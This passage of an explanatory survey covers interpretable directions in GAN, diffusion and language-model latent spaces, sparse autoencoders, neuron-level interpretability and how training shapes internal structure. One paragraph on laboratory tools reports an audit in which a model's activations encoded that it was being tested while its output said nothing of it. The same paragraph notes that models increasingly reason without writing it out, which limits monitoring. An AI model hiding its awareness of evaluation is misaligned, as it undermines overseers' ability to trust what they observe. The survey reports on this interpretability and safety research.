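where the first term penalises wrong guesses about the direction. The directions therefore drift towards effects that are easy to tell apart. Eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision then judged whether each direction acted consistently on ten codes and changed a single, easily interpreted factor. The table gives the share of positive judgements.

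| Directions | Handwritten digits | Anime faces | Celebrity faces | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Coordinate axes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Learned | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Few papers in this area include a random baseline like this one, which shows that training the directions doesn't always help. Learned directions did much better than random ones on digits and anime faces, but no better on celebrity faces. On ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, the coordinate axes were almost as good as the learned directions. The generator there was BigGAN, which also feeds the latent code directly into later layers, and this probably helps its axes. Directions can also be easy to tell apart without being interpretable. On anime faces, a predictor could identify random directions 85% of the time, but the raters accepted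 none of them.

The fourth search looks at single style numbers, or channels. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, studied StyleGAN2, which has 9,088 channels when it generates images 1,024 pixels wide. To find a channel for grey hair, they took pictures of grey-haired people and measured how many standard deviations each channel was from its usual value. Channels with a large average departure and little variation between the pictures ranked highest. They then checked by eye the top 30 channels for each of 26 attributes. They found at least one disentangled channel for 16 attributes, including exactly one each for gender, black hair and grey hair. They found none for the other ten, which included "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones".

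They also looked for channels that consistently affect one region of the picture, such as the mouth. In the face model, 31% of the channels they could test did so, compared with 15% in a car model and 8% in a bedroom model. Faces in the training set are all aligned the same way, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers judged all ten of the most localised channels for eyebrows meaningful, but only four of the ten for ears, and they call this count subjective.

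### What a successful search proves

Finding a direction that changes an attribute is only weak evidence that a latent space is disentangled. If the generator and the classifier are both smooth, the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the code is a direction that raises the score, however badly the space mixes its factors. For small edits to a single image, it is also easy to find a direction that changes one attribute and keeps the others fixed. Requiring 39 other attributes to stay fixed removes at most 39 of W's 512 dimensions, and some direction in the remaining 473 or more will raise the target attribute unless the target's gradient is a linear combination of the other 39 gradients.

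Finding a direction by search does not by itself show that factors organise the latent space. The direction should also work on images not used to find it, and it should work better than a random direction. If the claim is that the space is axis-aligned, changing one coordinate should be enough to change a factor.

Classifier boundaries and principal components cannot establish axis alignment, because both methods would return the same edits if W were rotated and the layers that compute the styles undid the rotation. But the network generally cannot compensate for a rotation of the style channels, because each one rescales a single feature map. The 16 attributes with their own channels are therefore evidence of partial axis alignment in a model that nobody trained for it, although the search had thousands of candidates per attribute and the researchers chose the successes by eye.

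Wu and colleagues also measured the spaces with DCI, using 40 classifiers to label generated faces. S is the space of style channels, and W+ allows a different *w* for each layer.

| Experiment | Space | Coordinates | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Z | 512 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| First | W | 512 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| First | S | 9,088 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
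| Second | W+ | 9,216 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Second | S | 9,088 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

The gain in DCI disentanglement from Z to W is consistent with the results of Karras and colleagues. The gain from W to S is harder to interpret because S has about 18 times as many coordinates, and Joshi and colleagues found that extra coordinates alone can raise the score. Comparing S with W+ is fairer because the two spaces are almost the same size. S still scores higher, but by 0.09 instead of 0.21. The two comparisons used different pictures and numbers of attributes, so their scores are not directly comparable.

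### Why age brings glasses

When Shen and colleagues aged faces in Progressive GAN, women tended to turn into men, and adding glasses changed both age and gender. These unintended changes reflect the training photographs, in which older men wear glasses more often. Age, gender and glasses were correlated to nearly the same degree in the real and generated photographs, and the angles between the boundary directions also showed these correlations. Moving along the glasses direction raised the age score a lot, but moving along the age direction hardly affected the glasses score.

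Their remedy is to subtract from one direction its overlap with another:

$$n_1-(n_1^\top n_2)\,n_2$$

Subtracting the overlap between two reading directions turns one of them into an editing direction. In the earlier portrait code, with $z_1=a+h$ and $z_2=h$, the reading direction was $(1,-1)$ for head angle and $(0,1)$ for hair length. Subtracting from the first its projection onto the second gives $(1,0)$, which turns the head without changing the hair. In Progressive GAN, the same subtraction gave an age direction that aged faces with much less effect on gender.

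In StyleGAN's W, the boundary directions for different attributes were almost perpendicular, so subtracting their overlap changed little, and ageing a face still added glasses. Perpendicular directions therefore do not guarantee independent edits, at least in a space where the attributes do not vary linearly. Shen and colleagues suspect that their linear boundaries are inaccurate in W, and suggest curved ones.

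Long steps along a direction also cause unintended changes. Edits in Z and W looked alike near the boundary, but far from it, turning a head in Z also changed the person's skin colour. In Progressive GAN, moving far enough along the gender direction produced a face that no longer looked like the original person.

Härkönen and colleagues found similar unintended changes in other generators. Making a car look sportier moved it onto an open road, and turning a dog often opened its mouth. Some edits had little or no effect on certain pictures. The direction for wrinkles aged adults but barely changed children, and the lipstick direction had little effect on male faces. A direction that works cleanly and consistently on selected faces can therefore fail on others.

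Wu and colleagues proposed attribute dependency as a measure of leakage. They change the target attribute by a set amount and average the changes in the other classifiers' scores, each divided by its usual spread. Their single channels leaked less than the directions from InterFaceGAN and GANSpace for the three attributes they compared: gender, grey hair and lipstick. These cases favour single channels, because an attribute could be compared only if all three methods had a direction for it, which excluded the ten attributes without a channel.

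Classifiers can give misleading results. One that has learned to recognise old age partly from glasses will rate a face as older when an edit adds glasses, even if the face still looks young. If the same classifier supplies the labels used to find the "age" direction, that direction will also add glasses. Shen and colleagues used the same classifier to find directions and to score the edits, so such an error would affect the direction and then raise its score.

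### Where a diffusion model keeps its code

A GAN's latent code determines the whole picture. Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, looks for an equivalent in diffusion models and finds four incomplete candidates. The starting noise mainly affects composition, and small changes to it can produce an entirely different picture. The text embedding has a strong influence, but blending a prompt for a dog with one for an astronaut on a horse produced the interior of a room. The compressed picture that a VAE decodes at the end behaves more like a JPEG file than a list of factors. The fourth candidate, the activity inside the denoising network, changes at every step.

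In many diffusion models that network is a U-Net. It shrinks the noisy picture through a series of layers to a small grid, the bottleneck, and then expands it again. In 2022 Kwon, Jeong and Uh proposed using the activity at the bottleneck, over all the denoising steps, as a latent space, and called it h-space. In the face model that Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, studied, the bottleneck holds 512 × 8 × 8 numbers, or 32,768 at each step. An edit adds a vector at every step *t*:

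$$h_t^{\text{edit}}=h_t+\gamma\,v_t$$

Haas and colleagues use faces to illustrate three properties that Kwon, Jeong and Uh reported: the same vector has the same effect on different pictures, its size controls the strength of the effect, and adding several vectors changes several attributes. Adding the difference between a smiling and a non-smiling face to a third face made it smile, and four successive edits changed expression, pose, age and glasses. These are selected pictures, so they show that such transfer is possible but not how often it fails.

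H-space is also only part of the latent code. The U-Net's skip connections carry information from the early layers to the late ones around the bottleneck. When Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two faces and kept the noise fixed, features such as gender switched between the images, but the backgrounds did not.

The GAN methods mostly work in diffusion models too. Principal components in h-space changed pose, gender, age and smile, while random directions of the same length made only minor changes and degraded the picture when they were lengthened. To find a direction for a named attribute, Haas and colleagues average the difference between the latent representations of pictures with and without it. Finding a smile direction took only a few labelled examples in h-space, compared with more than 200 in the space of starting noise. The unsupervised directions were harder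 to interpret in models of churches and bedrooms, and Haas and colleagues suggest that the method works better with aligned data such as faces.

They also measured leakage by editing 100 random faces along each direction and scoring the results with CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text. They repeated this ten times, then did the same after subtracting each direction's overlap with the others. The rows below show two of their five attributes.

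| Edit | Change in smile | Change in glasses | Change in age | Change in gender | Change in hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, original | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Glasses, after subtraction | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Age, original | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Age, after subtraction | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The original "glasses" direction changed the age score twice as much as the glasses score. After subtraction, it changed the glasses score most, as Haas and colleagues emphasise, but the effect on the hats score rose to almost the same level. Ageing a face still changed the glasses score by 0.38, only slightly less than before. The table cannot show whether this is because the attributes are not linear in h-space, the averaged differences are poor reading directions, or CLIP associates old faces with glasses.

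Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, adapted the method of Voynov and Babenko. At first the search failed on handwritten digits because it moved every picture towards a fixed, meaningless pattern, which made the direction easy to predict. They had to add a discriminator that penalises unrealistic results. Their "directions" are more flexible than a line, because a small network computes the shift from each picture's bottleneck activity. If an edit works on every picture, that consistency could therefore come from the network as well as from h-space.

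### Directions around a single picture

Principal components describe a whole collection and tend to give broad changes, so Haas and colleagues also searched around one picture at a time. At each denoising step, the Jacobian $J_t$ records how the network's noise prediction responds to every number in the bottleneck. Its singular value decomposition gives perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly they change the prediction:

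$$J_t=U_t\Sigma_tV_t^\top$$

The first column of $V_t$ is the direction with the largest effect. For a 256-pixel colour picture, $J_t$ has over six billion entries, so it is hard to compute in full. Haas and colleagues instead start with random vectors, multiply them repeatedly by $J_t^\top J_t$, and make them perpendicular to one another after each round. Each multiplication amplifies the directions with the largest effect most, so the vectors converge to them. Automatic differentiation computes these products without storing the matrix.

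This search found edits that PCA had missed, such as closing the eyes or raising the eyebrows. A mask can restrict it to one region of the face. The effects of these directions on the noise prediction are orthogonal, as in Simon and colleagues' definition of separate factors. This is not evidence of factors here, because every matrix has a singular value decomposition, including the Jacobian of an untrained network. Directions from one face also had similar effects on others, which is more informative, although Haas and colleagues show this only with examples.

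In *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) measured how closely directions agree across pictures. They used a different Jacobian, from the noisy picture to a condensed version of the bottleneck, and compared the leading directions of 100 samples. At the first denoising step, the strongest directions matched across samples far better than random directions would, so they could average the matches into shared directions. At later steps, many directions had effects of similar size, and shared directions became hard to define. The space of noisy pictures is also curved, so the original direction stops fitting as the picture changes. To strengthen an edit, they took several small steps and realigned the direction after each one.

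### Text-to-image models and transformers

In Stable Diffusion and its successors, the bottleneck may have no special role. Schaerf generated two pictures in parallel and copied one layer's activity from the second into the first, repeating this for every layer. In almost all the models, some layers set the picture's structure, some its content and some its colours and surface details, but the positions of these layers differed. The most important layers were late in the encoder half of the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, in the bottleneck and just after it in Stable Diffusion XL, and entirely in the decoder half in Kandinsky. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux use transformers, which have no encoder and decoder halves and so no equivalent bottleneck, yet their layers divide these roles in a similar way. These models therefore have no obvious layer for a method built for h-space, and a direction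 has to be specified together with a layer and a denoising step.

Evidence on how diffusion models arrange attributes is mixed. *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space*, a 2024 essay, describes a comparison of colours in which distances in StyleGAN's latent space matched human perception but distances in diffusion models did not. By contrast, *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that pictures in different artists' styles form separate clusters in h-space, which stay apart as the noise increases. These clusters show that style can be decoded from h-space, but not that moving from one cluster to another would leave the subject of the painting unchanged.

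Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on the activity of any layer, so they can search for directions without a bottleneck. The results still depend on judgement, such as Kong and colleagues' choice of how many features could be active. A concept slider, by contrast, is a small trained adjustment to the generator's weights, and the user can vary its strength. A slider that ages faces shows that training can add this control, but it is weaker evidence that the unmodified model already had a direction for age.

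Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, edit the code that a frozen encoder such as CLIP gives a picture, rather than the generator's own spaces, and train a diffusion model to decode the result. If they have labels, they rotate the code so that its axes match the labelled attributes as closely as possible. Otherwise they use a singular value decomposition, but they caution that its components are directions of maximum variance and may not be concepts. They compared the two methods on pictures of small squares, using an encoder trained on labels to predict the squares' positions and brightness. Both methods achieved the goal of changing a classifier's answer by actually changing the relevant feature in 17.5% of cases, so aligning the axes with the true factors gave no advantage on this measure, even with a supervised encoder.

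## Directions in large language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts one token after another. It has a list of numbers for each token, called the activation, rather than one small code that determines the whole output. The list passes through the model's layers, and each layer computes an update from the list and adds it to the list. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers and there are 26 layers, so a sentence of 20 tokens produces more than a million numbers.

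Information in these models flows only forwards. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of two sentences that begin "The bar", one about closing time and one about metal. The activation at "bar" cannot reflect the difference, because the words that distinguish the two meanings come later. A direction in a language model therefore belongs to a particular layer, and often to particular tokens, much as a direction in a diffusion model belongs to a layer and a denoising step. Ordinary training also imposes no prior on these activations and adds no independent noise to them, so the explanation for why VAEs align with the factors does not apply. Researchers instead search a trained model's activations for factors such as tense or sentiment, which they usually call concepts.

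### The linear representation hypothesis

The search usually starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents concepts as directions in its activations. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that this is a family of claims, and two of them matter most here. The first is that some weights $w$ can be applied to an activation $h$ so that $w\cdot h+b$ shows whether a concept is present. Researchers call these weights a linear probe, and they give a direction for reading the concept. The second is that a concept can be edited by steering, which means adding a multiple of a vector $v$ to the activation, $h+\alpha v$, to change the concept in the text that follows.

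A simple case shows how the two come apart. Suppose the activations with and without a concept form two Gaussian clouds with the same covariance Σ. The displacement between their centres and the weights of the best linear probe are

$$v=\mu_+-\mu_-,\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}v$$

If the displacement is (1, 1) and the variances within each cloud are 4 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second, the probe is (0.25, 1). It gives the first coordinate little weight because that coordinate varies so much for other reasons. Halving the scale of the first coordinate and doubling it again in the next layer leaves the model's output unchanged, but the displacement and the probe both become (0.5, 1).

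Whether a probe and a steering vector coincide depends on the coordinates. If an invertible matrix $A$ changes the activations $h$ to $Ah$, the steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$ and the probe $w$ becomes $A^{-\top}w$. Yao and colleagues conclude that treating one as the other requires first choosing how to measure lengths and angles. Inside an attention head, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, such a change can leave the model's output unchanged, so the angle between two directions there need not reflect anything about what the model computes.

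One proposed choice is the causal inner product, which *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) takes from earlier work. It rescales the model's final activations and its token vectors together, without changing any prediction, so that both kinds of direction live in one space. The accompanying definition also includes a condition called causal selectivity. If $\ell$ is the rescaled activation, $\bar\ell_m$ the direction of one concept and $z$ a different concept, then

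$$\Pr(z\mid \ell+\alpha\bar\ell_m)=\Pr(z\mid \ell)$$

This definition is close to what Shu and colleagues call restrictiveness. Under it, a vector that makes text more positive but also changes it to the past tense does not represent sentiment linearly, however well it controls sentiment.

### More features than dimensions

A language model deals with far more concepts than 2,304, so they cannot all have perpendicular directions. The superposition hypothesis holds that they share the space because only a few are present at once. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

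$$x=\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j f_j$$

where $x$ is an activation with $n$ numbers, the $f_j$ are the directions of $m$ features with $m$ much larger than $n$, and nearly all the strengths $a_j$ are zero for any one token.

Three features can share a plane in this way if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, with strength 1, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a threshold at zero removes the two false readings. When the first two are active together, the projection onto each of their directions is only 0.5. When all three are active, they cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were. A space with more dimensions can hold many more directions that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the interference between any one pair is small, but it can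 add up over thousands of features.

If the superposition hypothesis is right, a language model represents more features than its activation space has dimensions, so the features cannot each have their own axis. Each feature could still have its own coordinate in a larger space, and sparse autoencoders are meant to construct such a space.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers leave the language model unchanged and train a second, much simpler network on its activations:

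1. They run the model on a large body of text and collect the activations at one layer. Korznikov and colleagues used 500 million tokens.
2. An encoder turns each activation into a longer list, $z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}})$, where σ sets negative or small values to zero. For Gemma-2-2B they made the list 32 times as long as the activation, with 73,728 numbers.
3. A decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one learned feature.
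4. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1\big]$$

5. A person, or more often another language model, looks at the texts that activate a feature most and gives it a label.

Some sparse autoencoders penalise the number of active features instead of their total strength, and Top-K autoencoders keep only the *K* strongest. To steer with feature $f$, one sets its strength to α, decodes, and adds back the original reconstruction error. Because the decoder is linear, this amounts to adding $(\alpha-z_f)\,d_f$ to the activation, where $z_f$ is the feature's original strength and $d_f$ is its column in the decoder.

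The method assumes that features are directions that add together, with few active at once. It also assumes that the sparsest good reconstruction uses the model's own features, which fails when concepts occur together. Suppose two concepts with perpendicular directions always appear together, each with strength 1. The sparsity penalty is 2 for two separate features but only 1.41 for one merged feature that points between them and reconstructs the same activation, so the penalty favours the entangled representation.

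Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders could recover known features from artificial activations that satisfied the assumptions. They built the activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and sparsity. When all the features were equally common, a Top-K autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Three other leading designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one found only 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems to be the case in real models, Top-K recovered 43% and the other three between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, even when the hypothesis is true by construction.

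Real activations come with no list of true features, so the same researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they held part of the network at or near random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 to the ordinary versions' 0.90 on how well labels described the features, 0.69 to 0.72 on detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 to 0.72 on targeted edits. Such close results are a serious problem for those scores, although one of the three partly random versions was less random than it sounds. It kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, such a direction can still reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any target.

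### A test with four known concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, applied the methods of disentanglement research to language models. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences with four labelled concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). To correlate two concepts, they repeated sentences in which chosen values occurred together, such as positive sentiment and science. They trained autoencoders at several strengths of correlation, using the activations of two frozen models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

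The comparison covered ReLU and Top-K autoencoders; SpADE, which assumes less about the geometry of concepts; and SSAE, which learns from the differences between paired sentences. Linear probes trained with labels were the benchmark. They had the highest MCC, usually by a wide margin, until the correlation between the two concepts in the training sentences reached 0.9. SSAE's MCC stayed about the same even when the concepts were perfectly correlated, which agrees with the VAE results on paired pictures.

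The autoencoders' features scored high on the standard DCI measures of disentanglement and informativeness for every design, but low on completeness. Most features responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them to perform at its best.

Mueller and colleagues then steered the model using individual features. For each value of each concept, they chose the feature that correlated best with it, set that feature to five times its largest normal strength, and used probes at the model's last layer to measure the change in every concept. They define selectivity as the size of the intended change divided by the sum of the changes in all values of the other concepts. The table gives the averages.

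| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.1 | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Steering one concept also changed others. Every average selectivity is below 1, so the side effects together typically outweighed the intended effect. But they were spread over seven to nine other values, so a typical side effect was about half as large as the intended change at a selectivity of 0.25, and about 15% as large at 0.84. Some individual features were much more selective than the average. Correlation in the autoencoder's training data does not seem to be the main cause of the side effects, since raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 clearly lowered selectivity in only one of the six comparisons.

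Interference between features did not cause the side effects either. Steering two features at once changed the log-odds by almost exactly the sum of the two separate changes, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. Effects can add up like this even in an entangled code, such as the portrait code $z_1=a+h$, $z_2=h$.

The steering was extreme, and weaker steering might have had cleaner effects. The best feature for detecting a concept may also be the wrong one for controlling it, as other researchers have found. But people who steer with a labelled feature usually choose it by what activates it, so the experiment is close to common practice. The high DCI scores also did not predict the result.

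### Comparisons with simpler methods

If sparse autoencoders find a model's own concepts, their features should be good for detecting and changing those concepts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2. Supervised methods received 144 examples per concept. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it. For steering, another language model graded the output on whether it contained the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall steering score is out of 2 and drops sharply if any of these grades is low.

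| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference between the two averages | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

The linear probe is among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Choosing autoencoder features with labels raised detection scores from 0.70 to 0.92 but did not improve steering. These results are the clearest evidence for separating the two senses of the hypothesis, one about detection and the other about steering.

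The autoencoders performed poorly partly because of their labels. The 500 concepts came from automatic descriptions of the autoencoders' features, and such descriptions are often shallow or wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled features of Gemma-2-9B by matching them to the tags that people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose the steering strength separately for each feature. On several of the sites, steering then came close to AxBench's LoRA score, though still short of prompting. However, they kept at most the 50 best matches per site, and LoRA had been scored on different concepts. The result shows that some features steer well when labelled correctly, but not that an autoencoder will contain a good feature for a concept chosen in advance.

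Autoencoder features gave no consistent gain in detection from limited or poor data, even though a short list of meaningful features should be easier to learn from than thousands of mixed numbers. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks to test whether someone who already had five standard methods would gain by adding autoencoder features. The tests varied the number of examples from 2 to 1,024, made one class rare, and corrupted some of the labels, and none of these conditions produced a consistent gain. When the test texts differed from the training texts, the autoencoder features often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

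### Days of the week

Some concepts cannot be represented by a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that the days of the week lie in order around a circle in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to calculate, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. As with hue, no fixed direction leads from each day to the next. This contradicts the linear representation hypothesis only if the hypothesis requires every feature to be one-dimensional. Yao and colleagues also count a concept that fills a plane as linear, because the plane is a linear subspace.

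The 2024 paper also suggests that the circle represents time as continuous, so that a point between Monday and Tuesday would mean something like late on Monday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a smooth ring through the average activations of the seven days, moved an early-layer activation around it in equal steps, and measured the effect on later layers. The response changed little near each day and rapidly in between. The sensitivity of later layers to small changes dipped at each of the seven days, and the regions of low sensitivity stretched inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes.

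They also checked whether anything lay in the gaps between weekdays on the ring. In sentences that gave both a day and a clock time, 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekdays. The hour moved an activation at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, about as far as an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" did. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing an activation halfway to the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, but an equal push off the ring changed it by one or two hours. Nearly 50,000 excerpts from web pages also clustered around the seven days.

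The representations of the seven days do lie on a circle, but the model seems to use them as seven separate states. The sensitivity evidence is less direct than the rest because it relies on earlier findings that naturally occurring activations lie in insensitive regions. Part of the pattern also reflects each day's name being a separate token. Steering near the output produced a smoother response. Someone who saw only the seven points and the curve through them could easily have concluded that the model had a continuous factor.

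### Single neurons

Some researchers have questioned whether the search for new directions was necessary. Each layer contains neurons, units that apply a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the activation. Like StyleGAN's style channels, neurons are a natural place to look for axis alignment. Researchers had largely given up on them because many seemed to respond to unrelated things, and superposition was the standard explanation.

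Cammarata now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was wrong, at least for the image model on which it was first based. Changing that model's architecture, while keeping its size and training data the same, raised the share of interpretable neurons in its last layer from almost none to at least 99%. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that about 90% of neuron poles (the strongly positive or strongly negative end of a neuron's range) have one main job. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the 90% estimate depends on what counts as a single job and how many weak activations are included.

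Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report firmer measurements from a larger Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Using a short written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish texts that activate it from random texts 95% of the time. Random texts are an easy comparison, and none of the four tests of the descriptions measures whether changing a neuron leaves other concepts unchanged. In DCI terms, the work supports disentanglement but provides much less evidence about completeness. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the leading laboratories can check whether the methods work on models with unpublished architectures.

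### Partial tools at the laboratories

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down into understandable parts and explain how the parts work together. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a complete account has proved difficult, and that the team has moved most of its effort to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. The team changed its focus partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less, and because investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what was going on inside the model. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

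Lindsey finds tools that translate activations into text more promising. Anthropic already builds monitors with them, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a written description, a second copy turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations encoded that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

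The latent code in this autoencoder is a paragraph of English, so the method needs no list of features and no assumption that concepts are directions. But the training objective doesn't require the description to be true, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

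## How training conditions shape internal structure

Inspecting a finished model can reveal structure but not which part of training produced it. To find that out, researchers compare networks that produce the same output, or perform the same task, after different kinds of training. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that produce the same pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They hypothesise that ordinary training towards a fixed goal tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation".

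A representation is fractured if the network stores the information behind a single concept in disconnected pieces and uses them in different contexts. It is entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect one another, as when the neurons that change a person's hair colour also change the leaves in the background. The opposite is a unified factored representation. Kumar and colleagues apply these terms to a network's neurons and weights, not to a latent code.

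Suppose a picture gets brighter with distance from a vertical centre line at $x=0$. Two networks could compute the brightness as

$$w\,|x|\qquad\text{or}\qquad w_1\max(x,0)+w_2\max(-x,0)$$

If $w_1=w_2=w$, the pictures are identical. Raising $w$ brightens both halves, but raising $w_1$ brightens only the right half. The second network is fractured because it stores the same fact twice, and nothing keeps the two copies equal when a weight changes.

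### Two networks for one skull

Each network in the comparison draws only one picture. It takes a pixel's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. Recording one neuron's activity at every pixel produces another picture, which shows everything that neuron computes.

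The first set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and selected the most appealing. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then made new versions by randomly changing the weights of the networks that produced the chosen pictures, and occasionally adding neurons or connections. Visitors could publish a picture for others to develop further. Many discoveries were accidental. The skull's ancestors became symmetric between the 20th and 36th rounds, long before they looked like a skull.

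To make the second set, Kumar and colleagues rearranged each evolved network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the same picture. The resulting skull looked identical to the original.

The neurons in the evolved and trained networks produced different patterns. In the evolved network, symmetric patterns appeared in early layers and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the patterns were irregular, and the two sides did not match until the output layer.

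Changing one weight at a time showed a similar difference between the evolved and trained networks. In the evolved skull network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made an eye wink. In the evolved apple network, a single weight swung the stem around the top of the apple. Changing a single weight in the trained networks mostly distorted the picture, and one weight that changed the size of the apple also changed its stem.

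### What else differed

The trained network might have had clean features that were rotated, like the factors in the rotated portrait code. Kumar and colleagues tested this by applying PCA to each layer, which made the patterns only slightly more orderly. They also changed groups of weights in random directions, which is equivalent to changing one weight after a random rotation. The evolved network still kept its symmetry and the trained one still lost it. This is good evidence that the trained network had no hidden symmetry, since any mixture of symmetric features is also symmetric. It is weaker evidence about whether the factors were separate, because a random direction would mix even well-separated factors.

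The comparison covers only three pictures, and the researchers judged the patterns by eye. They chose which weight changes to illustrate but published them all. Networks with ordinary ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, were also irregular, so the disorder was not caused by the evolved networks' unusual activation functions, such as sines and Gaussians.

A bigger problem is that Picbreeder's visitors chose among networks with randomly altered weights. A network that fell apart after small changes would have had few attractive descendants, so selection probably favoured the property that the weight test measures. The networks trained by gradient descent were optimised only to reduce pixel errors. The target pictures also came from the evolved networks, so an orderly network was guaranteed to exist for each one, which would not be guaranteed for a photograph.

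The experiment therefore shows that networks with identical outputs can have very different internal structure, but it does not show which part of the evolutionary process caused the difference. It could have been the selection of robust networks, the early discovery of symmetry, the growth from small networks or human taste. Evolution alone does not seem to be enough, because when Woolley and Stanley used NEAT in 2011 to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, the resulting networks were much larger than the originals. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeats the Picbreeder process with vision-language models instead of people, which could help isolate the role of human taste, but the project did not aim to reproduce the quality of the original representations.

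### Changing the wiring or the objective

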